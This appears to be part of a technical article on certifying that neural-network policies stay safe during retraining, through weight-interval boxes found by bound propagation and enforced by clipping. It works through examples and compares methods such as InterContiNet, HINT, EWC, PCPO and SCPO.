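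Cutting the box in two does help. "Right" wins wherever h is between 0 and 1, and "left" wins wherever h is between 1 and 2, so both halves pass, which certifies the whole box. Wurm names this kind of branching over weight intervals as one of the approaches suited to the problem. The branching has to be selective, because halving every weight's interval once would split a box with 5,600 weights into 2⁵⁶⁰⁰ pieces.

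### Tighter bounds and what they cost

Linear bound propagation replaces each unit's two numerical limits with two linear functions, one below the unit's value and one above it. Because these are functions of earlier quantities, they can preserve the fact that two logits depend on the same unit. Wicker and colleagues adapted the technique to uncertain weights. To handle a product of a weight W and a value z, they used inequalities published by McCormick in 1976, such as

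W z ≥ W^L z + W z^L − W^L z^L

This is a rearrangement of (W − W^L)(z − z^L) ≥ 0, which holds because neither bracket can be negative. The first example also needs the matching upper bound for the unsafe logit, and the subtraction is done before minimising. The lowest possible lead is then (1 − 2α)(1 − α), so the inequalities certify every α up to the true limit of 0.5. They still reach 0.5 when the two extra ReLU units separate h from the logits, where subtraction alone certified only up to 0.2.

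CROWN is a widely used linear method that works backwards from the output. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced it for changes to the input and used it to certify networks with more than 10,000 neurons. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) extended it to interval weights. For each unit, CROWN uses either a lower or an upper linear function, depending on the sign of the weight that multiplies the unit's output. If the weight's interval contains zero, the sign is unknown, and CROWN has to use a constant bound instead. This happens when the interval's half-width exceeds the weight's magnitude, so CROWN's advantage over IBP is likely to shrink in large boxes.

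Zonotopes offer another way to keep track of shared units. A zonotope is a centre plus multiples of variables that each range from −1 to 1, and several quantities can use the same variable. In the first example we can write h = 1 + α e₁, p = 2 + α e₂ and q = 1 + α e₃. The difference between the logits is then

1 + α e₁ + α e₂ − α e₃ + α² (e₁e₂ − e₁e₃)

Part of the movement in h cancels. A zonotope cannot contain products of variables, so the simplest version replaces e₁e₂ and e₁e₃ with two new, unrelated variables. The lowest lead is then 1 − 3α − 2α², so the method certifies α up to about 0.28. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also mention zonotopes as a possible shape for the certified region itself, but work out the details only for boxes.

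*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes a general trade-off between accuracy and running time, in which interval limits are efficient to compute and polynomial approximations such as Taylor models are tighter but slower. The tighter methods need even more computation when the weights are uncertain. The Frozen Lake network has fewer than 20 inputs but about 5,600 weights, so a zonotope that gives each uncertain quantity its own variable needs hundreds of times more variables for weight changes than for input changes. Anisimov and colleagues note that CROWN could replace IBP in SafeAdapt but would need more computation. The search for a large box repeats the calculation hundreds of times or more, and each repetition would take longer.

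### Measurements on real networks

Wicker and colleagues compared the two kinds of bound on a Bayesian network that advises aircraft whether to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The network had one hidden layer of 512 units, and both its weights and its inputs varied. For each of four safety properties, they computed a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a randomly drawn network is safe:

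| Property | IBP bound | IBP time | Linear bound | Linear time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.39% | 136 s | 97.98% | 723 s |
| 2 | 97.01% | 117 s | 98.67% | 628 s |
| 3 | 99.99% | 26 s | 99.99% | 139 s |
| 4 | 99.99% | 26 s | 99.99% | 148 s |

The linear bounds took about five times as long as IBP and gained less than two percentage points. IBP was already above 97 percent, which left little room for improvement, so these figures do not show how much linear bounds would help a deeper policy.

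On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they compared IBP with sampling. For a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, the guaranteed probability came within 5 percent of an estimate from 500 randomly drawn networks. This is good evidence that weight intervals can be useful beyond toy examples. But the image changes were tiny (at most 0.001 per pixel), and the boxes only had to cover the spread of the network's own weight distribution. Retraining for a new task may require moving the weights much further, which would take larger boxes, where the intervals are looser.

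The two papers on safe retraining do not report how much wider their logit intervals are than the true ranges. Anisimov and colleagues leave the size of the certified region, and how it depends on the network's architecture, to future work.

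## Finding a box large enough to be useful

A box with every half-width at zero passes the safety test if the source policy does, but it allows no retraining. A useful box has to be wider, and widening one parameter's interval loosens the bounds on the logits and leaves less room to widen the others.

### The volume problem

Anisimov and colleagues centre the box on the source weights and look for the half-widths that solve

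maximise Σ_i log α_i subject to B(α) ≥ δ

Here B(α) is the IBP lower bound on the surrogate in the worst safety-critical state, and δ is the threshold M/(1 + M). The volume of the box is the product of the widths 2α_i, so the box with the largest sum of logarithms also has the largest volume. Using logarithms avoids numerical underflow. With 5,600 weights and half-widths of 0.01, the product of the half-widths would be 10⁻¹¹²⁰⁰, which is too small for a standard floating-point number. The logarithms also keep the search from shrinking any interval to zero width, because log α_i goes to minus infinity as α_i approaches zero.

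Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give each weight separate lower and upper limits and require only that the box contain the current weights. This can allow a much larger box. In the one-unit example network, raising the safe logit's weight p can only help, so with endpoint arithmetic a lopsided box needs no upper limit on p, whereas a symmetric box must limit p to the same distance above its starting value as below it.

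### Two alternating updates

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to put a price on violating it. The Lagrangian adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(α, λ) = Σ_i log α_i + λ (B(α) − δ)

The program looks for a point where L is as large as possible in α and as small as possible in λ. The derivative of L with respect to λ is B(α) − δ, so a downhill step in λ, followed by an uphill step in α, gives

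λ ← max(0, λ − η_d (B(α) − δ))

α_i ← α_i + η_p (1/α_i + λ ∂B/∂α_i)

where η_d and η_p are step sizes. When the box fails the test, B(α) − δ is negative and λ rises. The term 1/α_i always widens the interval. The other term narrows it, because a wider interval can only lower the bound, and λ determines how strongly.

The update equations printed in Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' paper have the wrong signs for its Lagrangian, |T(α)| + λ(δ − φ_IBP), where |T(α)| is the size of the box and φ_IBP is the upper bound on the error. The updates should add the gradient for α and subtract it for λ, but the printed equations do the reverse. As printed, they would shrink the box and increase λ while the constraint was satisfied. They would be correct for the negated Lagrangian, −|T(α)| + λ(φ_IBP − δ), which is the usual form for minimisation. The mistake is probably only in the write-up, since the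 boxes grew in the experiments.

The example network shows the updates at work. Its hidden weight is v = 1, and the safe and unsafe logits are p·h and q·h with p = 2 and q = 1. With endpoint arithmetic and a separate half-width for each weight, the box passes if the margin

m = (2 − α_p)(1 − α_v) − (1 + α_q)(1 + α_v)

is positive. We can use m in place of B(α) − δ, because both are positive for the same boxes. With η_p = 0.01, η_d = 10 and half-widths of 0.1 to start, the first steps are:

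| Step | λ | α_v | α_p | α_q | Margin m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.215 | 0.271 | 0.259 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.246 | 0.08 |

λ starts at zero, and all three intervals widen equally until the box fails. Then λ rises, and the interval for the hidden weight shrinks sharply while the one for p keeps growing. By step 10 the half-widths are about 0.12, 0.34 and 0.29.

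### Why the final box needs its own certificate

The boxes after steps 2 and 3 fail the test, so stopping there would return a box without a proof. The updates push the search back towards passing boxes, but the last one may still fail. In the supervised experiments, the search also uses soft accuracy and batches of 400 or 1,024 examples, while the guarantee covers true accuracy on the whole evaluation set.

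Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore test the finished box separately. Anisimov and colleagues save boxes along the way and use the last one that passes the exact safety rule in every critical state. This test must require the bound to be strictly greater than δ, as their theorem does. Their optimisation problem also allows equality, but then IBP can't exclude a tie between a safe and an unsafe action.

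A box that fails certification is still worth keeping, because if the source policy passes with some margin, shrinking all the intervals towards the source weights eventually produces a box that passes.

### The largest box in the example

For this network we can find the best box by hand. The Lagrangian is log α_v + log α_p + log α_q + λm, and setting its three derivatives to zero gives

α_p (1 − α_v) = α_q (1 + α_v) = α_v (3 − α_p + α_q) = 1/λ

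At the edge of what the test allows, m = 0. Multiplying out m and inserting the first two equalities turns this into

2(1 − α_v) − 1/λ = (1 + α_v) + 1/λ, so 1/λ = (1 − 3α_v)/2

Substituting for α_p, α_q and λ in the remaining equality leaves an equation in α_v alone:

3α_v³ + α_v² − 9α_v + 1 = 0

Its only root between 0 and 1/3 is about 0.113, which makes α_p about 0.373 and α_q about 0.297. The product of the three half-widths is 0.0125, compared with 0.2³ = 0.008 for the best box with equal half-widths. Using separate half-widths therefore gives a box with 56 percent more volume, but reduces the hidden weight's half-width from 0.2 to about 0.113.

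This follows from the chain of equalities, where each product is a half-width multiplied by the rate at which widening that interval reduces the margin. The products are equal at the optimum, so each interval reduces the margin by the same amount, here about a third of the original lead of 1. Widening the interval for v both lowers the safe bound and raises the unsafe one. This reduces the margin about three times as fast as widening the interval for p or q, so the interval for v is about a third as wide.

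The differences can compound with depth. With 64 units per layer and weights of average size 0.1, the intervals for the units' values grow about 6.4-fold from one layer to the next. If those values are of similar size throughout the network, equal shares make a weight's interval 6.4 times narrower for each layer that follows it, or about 1,700 times narrower when four layers follow. Early layers can therefore end up nearly frozen.

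In the example, the interval for v is narrow only because the bounds are loose. The true safety condition allows α_v up to 1 with α_p and α_q up to 0.5, which gives a box with 20 times the volume of the best one that endpoint arithmetic can certify.

### Why the largest box is not the most useful

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran one search for 1,000 steps and tested boxes from different stages by training on a second task inside them. The boxes were still growing at the end, but the best results on the second task came from boxes found early. They attribute this to the search continuing to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that matter for the next task stay almost fixed.

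The volume measure encourages this trade, since halving the interval of a useful weight and quadrupling that of a useless one doubles the volume. On the standard four-by-four lake, the volume can grow without limit. The first-layer weights for a square have no effect when the agent is elsewhere, and half of the 16 squares, including the holes, are not safety-critical on the old lake. The safety test therefore places no limit on the weights for these squares, and the search can keep widening their intervals. Some widening is useful, since an old hole may be solid ice on the new lake, but further widening soon stops helping.

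Volume also depends on how the network represents a policy. If we divide v in the example by 10 and multiply p and q by 10, the logits stay the same. Rescaling the box in the same way gives half-widths of 0.0113, 3.73 and 2.97. The new box has ten times the volume but contains the same policies.

The simplest remedy is to save boxes during the search and stop the search before it converges. On MNIST digits, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran 200 steps and saved every twentieth box, for a total of 10. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they saved every second box, for a total of 100. Each saved box gets its own certificate, and during retraining the program projects onto one of the boxes. Since every box is safe, their union is too, and it can extend in directions that no single box covers.

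### Freezing weights to make room for others

Another remedy is to fix some weights at their current values and maximise the volume over the rest. Frozen weights use none of the margin, so freezing the right ones can help even though it makes the box flat in most directions. In the example, freezing v lets p and q each move by up to 0.5, compared with 0.373 and 0.297 in the largest box. If the next task depends on v instead, freezing p and q lets v move by up to 0.333, almost three times as far as before.

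To choose which weights to freeze, the program needs an estimate of each weight's importance. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried two measures, Fisher information and synaptic intelligence. Fisher information, which EWC also uses, measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities change when a weight changes slightly. Synaptic intelligence adds up how much each weight's movement during training reduced the loss. Without data from the next task, the program freezes the weights most important for the old one, because their intervals use up the margin fastest. With a small sample of next-task data, which the paper calls a lookahead buffer, it can leave the weights that matter for the next task trainable and freeze the rest.

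They compared these options on MNIST digits split into tasks of two digits each, in a version where the network isn't told which task an image belongs to. Without freezing, accuracy on the second task was only 0.20. With next-task data, averages over 15 runs were:

| Share of weights frozen | Synaptic intelligence | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
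| 82.5% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 85% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Without next-task data, the best accuracy was about 0.39, with 5 percent of the weights frozen, and it fell to 0.14 when half were frozen. The improvement from next-task data is too large to be due to the random seeds, but individual runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.18 at the best setting and about 0.25 without next-task data. The 0.73 is also the best of seven settings tried on this task. Anyone choosing the frozen share in advance may do worse, especially since accuracy collapses when the share is slightly too high.

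In fine-tuning for hate-speech detection and sentiment analysis, freezing with next-task data did at least as well as no freezing in every setting tested, while freezing without that data made little difference. If an engineer guesses the next task wrongly, the box may be useless for the actual next task. It is still safe, because the next-task data affect only the box's shape and the certificate depends only on the old task.

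A softer version penalises wide intervals for important weights instead of freezing those weights, but the experiments tested only freezing. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also adjust the source network before computing any box. After training on two digits, their classifier confidently assigned new digits to one of the old classes, so its weights would have had to change a lot before it could predict anything else. To reduce the change needed, they added a training penalty for confident answers on random noise. The penalty partly conflicts with the box search, because the intervals can be wider when the correct class has a larger lead on old images.

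### InterContiNet and HINT

InterContiNet, described in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, instead shrinks a box that starts out large. It first trains the centres of the intervals as an ordinary network. It then makes each radius as large as it can be while keeping the interval inside the previous task's interval (for the first task, the engineer chooses a maximum), and shrinks the radii by gradient steps on the worst-case loss. It stops when the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the network's actual accuracy. In one run on images of clothing, the network classified 95.3 percent of the first task's images correctly, so setting the fraction to 95 percent guaranteed an accuracy of about 90.5 percent on those images from then on.

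Nothing in this procedure favors a large box. The loss alone would shrink every radius to zero, and only the stopping rule prevents it. To imitate the shrinking phase on the example network, we can start all three half-widths at 0.25 and take small gradient steps until the box passes. The half-widths end at about 0.18, 0.23 and 0.22, with a product of 0.0094, or three-quarters of the best value. This supports Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' objection that InterContiNet accepts any valid region, but it doesn't show how much InterContiNet loses in practice, because the shortfall depends on the starting point.

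InterContiNet's own measurements are less discouraging. Stricter accuracy guarantees made the region shrink faster, but even the strictest setting left room to learn, and the network could still learn new tasks at the end of a sequence of 20. InterContiNet measured size as the sum of the radii, because a single frozen weight makes the volume zero. But the sum would be a poor objective for the search. In the example, the box with the largest sum freezes v and divides a total radius of 1 between α_p and α_q.

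*HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024) attributes InterContiNet's difficulties to the number of intervals it has to manage. HINT uses a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs the weights of the first. Each task has a short embedding vector with an interval for every entry. The hypernetwork uses IBP to turn this small box into intervals for all the weights, so training adjusts far fewer intervals.

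When the network knew which task each image came from, HINT did much better than InterContiNet:

| Dataset | InterContiNet | HINT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.6% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.0% | 79.2% |

But these results don't show that HINT found larger regions of shared safe weights, because in this setting it generates separate weights for each task. The comparison is more direct when HINT uses one set of weights for all tasks, taken from the overlap of the embedding boxes. HINT then reached 79.3 percent on MNIST, against 77.8 for InterContiNet, and 74.0 percent on CIFAR-10, against 69.5, but only about 15 percent on CIFAR-100.

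HINT's guarantee is also weaker. The hypernetwork keeps training on new tasks, and updating its weights can change the intervals it produces for old tasks. Only a penalty discourages this, much as in EWC. Krukowski and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only while the penalty is effective, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left HINT out of their comparison for that reason. An engineer who needs a proof would have to certify the intervals again after each update.

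### Computing time

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues timed the methods on two MNIST tasks with a small convolutional network, averaging over 50 runs:

| Method | Total time | Time spent on the box |
|---|---|---|
| Box search with projection | 43.2 s | 12.9 s |
| InterContiNet | 70.1 s | 51.8 s |
| A-GEM (replays old examples) | 20.3 s | none |
| Plain training | 16.1 s | none |
| EWC | 15.2 s | none |

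Finding the box took a quarter of the time that InterContiNet needed for its intervals. The whole procedure took 27.1 seconds longer than plain training. Finding the box accounts for 12.9 of those seconds, or just under half, although the paper attributes most of the overhead to it. The box's share should shrink with longer retraining, because the program computes the box once per task but projects after every step.

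### What a single box misses

Safe networks also exist far from any box around the source policy. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ orderings, so each safe policy has at least that many equally safe copies.

A box generally can't include two of them. For example, a small network might have two hidden units. The first has the value 2 and feeds only the safe logit, and the second has the value 1 and feeds only the unsafe logit, both through weights of 1. Swapping the units gives the same logits, 2 and 1. A box that contains both versions also contains their midpoint, where each unit has the value 1.5 and feeds both logits through weights of 0.5. Both logits are then 1.5, so the safe action no longer has the higher logit.

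Missing the copies does no harm in itself, since they compute the same policies. Missing safe networks in which several weights change together is more serious. In the first example, p = 5 with q = 4 is as safe as p = 2 with q = 1, but a box can't express the rule that q may rise as long as p rises at least as much. Every network in the box must be safe, even if q rises while p falls.

Building a new box around the retrained weights lets the policy move further from its original weights. Even at the worst corner of the largest box in the example, the safe logit leads by about 0.29, so that corner can be the centre of another certified box. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues keep some data from old tasks, they recompute the box whenever accuracy on the new task falls short of a target. They store 200 examples per task and recompute the box up to seven times in the hardest setting. SafeAdapt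 could do the same without storing any experience, because its list of critical states stays available, but Anisimov and colleagues compute only one box around each source policy.

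## The projection step during retraining

Once a box has its certificate, retraining needs only one extra operation. After each ordinary training step, the program moves every weight that has left its interval to the nearer end of that interval. Anisimov and colleagues add this to PPO, where L and U are the lower and upper limits of the box:

```
θ ← source weights
while steps remain and the reward is below its target:
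    run the policy on the new task for 2,048 steps
    repeat 10 times:
        for each batch of 64 steps:
            θ ← optimiser step on the batch
            θ ← min(max(θ, L), U)      (clip every weight)
```

The last line is the whole projection. It runs 320 times for every 2,048 steps of experience. Each run takes about 11,000 comparisons for the Frozen Lake policy's 5,600 weights, which is negligible next to the gradient calculation. PPO already has two other operations called clipping, but neither keeps the weights near their starting values. One limits the credit for changing an action's probability, and the other shortens gradients longer than 0.5.

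Everything above the last line can vary. On Frozen Lake, for example, PPO's bonus for trying varied actions is ten times as large in retraining as in the original training.

Clipping only once, at the end of retraining, would also give a safe policy, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define the projected update for fine-tuning this way. But it can undo part of what the training achieved. Suppose the new task requires two weights to add up to 2. Both start at 0, and the first may not exceed 0.5. Unconstrained training raises both equally and stops at (1, 1), so clipping at the end gives (0.5, 1), which adds up to only 1.5. With clipping after every step, the first weight stops at 0.5 and the second continues to 1.5, if its interval extends that far.

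PPO also trains a critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect from each state. The program uses these estimates to compute the advantages. SafeAdapt clips only the policy network, which chooses actions, because the safety rule concerns only its logits. A badly wrong critic can push the policy in a useless direction, but clipping still keeps it in the box. If the two networks shared layers, the program would have to clip the shared weights too.

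### Why clipping finds the nearest point

Let θ̂ be the weights that the optimiser proposes. The squared distance from θ̂ to a point θ in the box is

‖θ − θ̂‖² = Σ_i (θ_i − θ̂_i)²

The box limits each weight separately, so the sum can be minimized one term at a time. If θ̂_i lies in its interval, clipping leaves it unchanged and the term is zero. Otherwise, clipping moves it to the nearer end of the interval, which gives the smallest possible term because the term grows with the distance from θ̂_i.

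Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. In effect it measures distance in a different unit for each weight, and the matching projection minimises

Σ_i d_i (θ_i − θ̂_i)², with every d_i > 0

Multiplying a term by a positive factor does not change the point at which it is smallest. The minimizer is therefore the same clipped point, so Adam needs no special projection.

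This argument fails for optimisers that also account for interactions between weights, as natural-gradient methods do. Suppose such a method measures the squared size of a change (a, b) as a² + 1.6ab + b², and the reward gradient is (1, 0.5). The scaled step then points along (0.6, −0.3). If the first weight is already at its upper limit, clipping leaves (0, −0.3). The clipped policy is still safe because it is in the box, but lowering the second weight reduces the reward, since the gradient is positive in that weight. Under the method's own distance, the nearest allowed change is (0, 0.18), which raises the second weight and so increases the reward.

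### Other shapes

Projecting onto a ball is also simple: the program shortens the move from the centre until it fits within the radius. Projecting onto a zonotope is harder because the directions in which it extends are usually not at right angles, so changing the multiplier for one direction changes the best values of the others. The program would have to solve a separate optimisation problem after every training step to find the nearest point.

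Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that any approximate projection is good enough for safety if its result lies in the certified region. For a zonotope, a solver can stop early as long as it keeps every multiplier between −1 and 1.

Pulling the whole step back towards the source weights until it lies inside the region takes even less computation. This works for any convex region, but one narrow interval can limit the change in every weight. If the region freezes a single weight, any step that changes that weight shrinks to zero, whereas clipping would discard only the change to the frozen weight.

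### A clipped step in the example network

In the example network from the previous sections, the safe logit is p·v and the unsafe one q·v, with v = 1, p = 2 and q = 1 at the start. Suppose a training step on the new task proposes the weights (1.05, 1.20, 1.60), and the program clips them to the largest box that endpoint arithmetic can certify:

| Weight | Certified interval | Proposed | After clipping |
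|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.887 to 1.113 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| p | 1.627 to 2.373 | 1.20 | 1.627 |
| q | 0.703 to 1.297 | 1.60 | 1.297 |

With the proposed weights, the unsafe action would score 1.05 × 1.60 = 1.68 and the safe one 1.26. After clipping, the safe action scores 1.71 and the unsafe one 1.36. The program clips p and q without computing any logits or checking whether the proposed policy is unsafe, so it would have clipped them in the same way if the proposed values had been harmless.

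### What happens at the boundary

A weight at its upper limit can still move down, and a weight at its lower limit can still move up. The clipping cancels only the gradient components that point out of the box. With plain gradient steps, each weight therefore moves in the direction that its gradient favours or stays where it is, so a small enough clipped step doesn't lower the reward. (PPO's gradients are noisy estimates, so real runs can still get worse from one step to the next.)

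Training stalls when nothing useful is left of the gradient. This happens when three conditions hold:

- every weight strictly inside its interval has a gradient of zero;
- every weight at its upper limit has a gradient of zero or above;
- every weight at its lower limit has a gradient of zero or below.

To a first approximation, no small move within the box can then raise the reward. A better policy may still exist elsewhere in the box, because the reward is not a single-peaked function of the weights.

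Learning stalls completely in the example if the new task rewards the old unsafe action and the network can't distinguish the tasks. Training then increases (q − p)·v by lowering p and v and raising q. All three weights reach their limits at the corner (0.887, 1.627, 1.297), where the safe logit still leads by 0.29. The gradient there is about (−0.33, −0.89, 0.89), far from zero, but every component points out of the box. An engineer can recognise this kind of stall by comparing the full gradient with what remains after clipping. If the full gradient is large and the clipped one is near zero, the box is limiting learning, and more training won't help.

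A weight can reach its limit quickly. With a learning rate of 0.0003, as in SafeAdapt's experiments, Adam typically moves a weight by at most about 0.0003 per step. If the interval's half-width is 0.01, a weight that starts at the center and keeps moving in one direction could reach the limit in about 34 steps, a tenth of the steps in one round of PPO.

Adam can also keep a weight at its limit for longer than necessary. It steps along a running average of past gradients, which usually keeps 90 percent of its old value at each step. If a weight's gradient has long been 1 and then changes to −1, the average turns negative only on the seventh step. Clipping changes the weight but not this average, so the weight stays at its limit until the average changes sign. The delay adds some training time but doesn't affect safety.

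### Choosing among several boxes

The search for a large box can save several certified boxes along the way, and the program then has to choose one for each projection. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe two rules. The first clips the proposed weights to every box and keeps the result closest to the proposal:

o* = the box o that minimises ‖Π_o(θ̂) − θ̂‖²

Here Π_o means clipping to box o. The second rule keeps the clipped result with the lowest loss on the current batch of new-task data.

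In the example, the alternative box could freeze v and let p and q each move by 0.49. Clipping (1.05, 1.20, 1.60) to this box gives (1, 1.51, 1.49), which is 0.33 from the proposal. The distance with the box in the table is 0.52, so the alternative is chosen under the first rule. The safe action still scores higher, by 1.51 to 1.49.

Distance treats all weights alike, so the first rule can favour a box that preserves large moves in weights that hardly affect the new task. It can also keep the policy in one box when another would be better. Suppose one box allows the first of two weights to move by 1 and the second by 0.1, and another box has these limits reversed. Once training has moved the first weight by 1, a small step in the second weight always leaves the policy closer to the first box. The policy can't move to the second box without first giving up most of its progress in the first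 weight.

The loss rule can make that jump in a single step if doing so gives a lower loss on the batch. It needs a forward pass for every saved box, so up to 100 per step with the CIFAR-10 settings. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use it for CIFAR-10 and for their text classifiers, where they retrain only a small part of the network.

### A sequence of tasks

When the policy has to stay safe on several old tasks, its weights must lie in a certified box for each of them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues train on each new task inside the current box, compute another box for the task just learned, and intersect the two. For each weight, the program keeps the higher lower limit and the lower upper limit. If one box allows 0.8 to 1.2 and the other 1.1 to 1.5, the weight must then stay between 1.1 and 1.2. The permitted region can only shrink as tasks accumulate.

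The algorithm stops when the intersection is empty. (The printed test checks the first task's box, which never changes in the loop, so it is presumably a misprint for the current one.) Clipping keeps the retrained weights in the old box, and the new box must contain those same weights, so the two boxes share at least one point whenever the search finds a new one. The intersection is therefore empty only when the search finds no valid box for the new task, most likely because the network couldn't learn that task well enough inside the old box. The weights at that point are still safe for all the earlier tasks.

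A very thin intersection is probably a more common problem than an empty one. If the retrained weights are at the upper limits of the old box, training on the next task can only lower them.

### Moving the box

The program can also compute a new box around the retrained weights and continue training there. Safety carries over by induction:

1. The source weights pass the safety test, so they can be the centre of a certified box.
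2. If the current box has a certificate, every policy in it passes the test, including the one that training has reached.
3. That policy passes with some margin, because the certificate requires the surrogate to be strictly above its threshold throughout the box. IBP is exact for a single set of weights, and its bounds change gradually as the intervals widen. Some box with positive half-widths around the new weights must therefore pass as well.

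Step 3 guarantees some room to move, but not how much. At the stalled corner in the example, a new box with equal half-widths can extend 0.062 in each direction, compared with 0.2 around the source weights. If training goes to the worst corner of that box too, the next half-width is about 0.037. The boxes keep shrinking as the policy approaches, but never reaches, a tie between the two actions.

Moving the box helps much more if the new task moves the parameters in a harmless direction. No single safe box contains both the original network and the equally safe network with p = 5 and q = 4, but a chain of 24 boxes with equal half-widths, each centred on a point in the previous box, connects them.

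Each new box requires another search and further access to the old task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use stored examples from all the earlier tasks together, so the new box covers every task without intersecting separate boxes. The engineer's proof from before retraining covers only the first box, so a fault in any later search could let an unsafe policy through.

### How a penalty behaves instead

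EWC has a penalty in place of hard limits. In its usual form, it trains the network to maximise

J(θ) − (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_source,i)²

where J is the reward on the new task, F_i is the Fisher information of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training settles where the reward gradient g_i balances the pull of the penalty, λF_i(θ_i − θ_source,i). At that point the weight has moved by

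θ_i − θ_source,i = g_i / (λF_i)

Anisimov and colleagues set λ to 5,000. For a weight with F_i = 0.0001, λF_i is 0.5, so any remaining reward gradient above 0.1 carries the weight past a half-width of 0.2. Doubling λ doubles this threshold, but a large enough gradient can still exceed it at any finite λ. Clipping keeps the weight within the half-width however large the gradient is.

The penalty is weakest where the old data provide little information. Anisimov and colleagues estimate F from at most 1,000 states that the agent met in its original training. If a square of the frozen lake is missing from this sample, the first-layer weights for that square have zero Fisher information and EWC doesn't restrain them. If the square is next to a hole, SafeAdapt's list includes it, so the certificate limits those weights.

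EWC has one practical advantage over clipping, since it penalizes weight changes in proportion to their estimated harm, while clipping does nothing until a weight reaches its limit. An engineer could combine the two by training with the EWC penalty and clipping after each step, and the proof for the box would still hold.

### Projections onto other sets

Projection is an established idea in safe reinforcement learning, but the earlier methods mostly project onto a set that they estimate afresh at each update, for the task that the agent is currently learning. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) introduced PCPO, which its authors describe as inspired by projected gradient descent. PCPO first takes a step that improves the reward and keeps the new policy close to the old one. It then projects the result onto the policies whose expected total cost stays below a limit b,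 where a cost might be a collision. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) writes the constraint as

J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ b

J_c(π_k) is the expected cost of the current policy, and A_c measures how much more an action costs than the current policy's average in that state. The states come from running the current policy, so the left side only estimates the new policy's cost. PCPO replaces this estimate with a linear function of the weights, so the permitted set is everything on one side of a plane and the projection has a simple formula. Suppose the current cost is 0.04, the limit is 0.05, and the cost's gradient is (0.1, 0). A proposed move of (0.3, 0.2) has a predicted cost of 0.07. The projection changes it to (0.1, 0.2), which lowers the predicted cost to 0.05.

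The true cost can still exceed the limit because it isn't linear. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO) therefore proves an upper bound on the violation in each update, whereas a certified box rules out any violation of its rule. *CSPO* (2026) notes that PCPO enforces the constraint only after the reward step. Clipping does too, but the set it projects onto is proven to satisfy the rule.

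Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, start from a limit on the total cost of a run and break it into one condition per state. They use a Lyapunov function L, which assigns each state x a number that satisfies

d(x) + γ E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x)

where d(x) is the immediate cost and x′ the next state. Applying the inequality again and again along a run shows that the expected total cost is at most L at the start. If that number is within the limit, so is the cost. Their θ-projection moves the weights to a point that meets these conditions.

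Infinitely many states impose infinitely many conditions, so Chow and colleagues approximate each condition by a linear function of the weights and average over sampled states. The average can hide a violation. If two states each have room for an increase of 0.1, changes of −0.3 and 0.4 average to 0.05 and pass, although the second state is far over its limit. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like PCPO, has no provable safety guarantee, because it ignores errors in the networks that estimate future costs. On a robot-navigation task, every algorithm they compared ended with costs above the limit, which they attribute to these errors, to randomness and possibly to an overly strict limit. Their alternative version, which corrects actions instead of weights, often violated the constraints less.

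*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) avoids proofs about neural networks because verifying a network repeatedly during training takes too much computation. Its method, Revel, starts from a simple symbolic policy that a program can verify efficiently. It trains a more flexible, partly neural policy to imitate the simple one, improves the flexible policy by gradient steps, and then projects back by searching for a verified simple policy that behaves similarly. This search is much harder than clipping, but Revel works with continuous states and actions, which SafeAdapt cannot handle. A meta-review for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, lists as an advantage that the set of safe simple policies can grow with experience. A certified box, by contrast, stays fixed unless the engineer computes a new one.

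The closest relative of the certified box is SCPO, which Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, published in the same month as the paper by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues. It also projects weights onto a region of safe weights, but builds a new region at every step from measurements. The engineer supplies a safety score g(θ) that is zero or below when the policy is safe, and the program can measure this score but not differentiate it. Cao and Borrelli assume that g curves by no more than a constant K, so that a change Δ in the weights is safe if

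g(θ) + ∇g(θ)·Δ + (K/2)‖Δ‖² ≤ 0

For a single score, the changes that meet this condition form a ball. Since the gradient ∇g is unknown, the program measures g for a handful of recent candidate steps and searches only combinations of those steps, so the problem is small even for a large network. To start from a safe policy, Cao and Borrelli take a simple backup controller and add a neural network whose output is initially zero.

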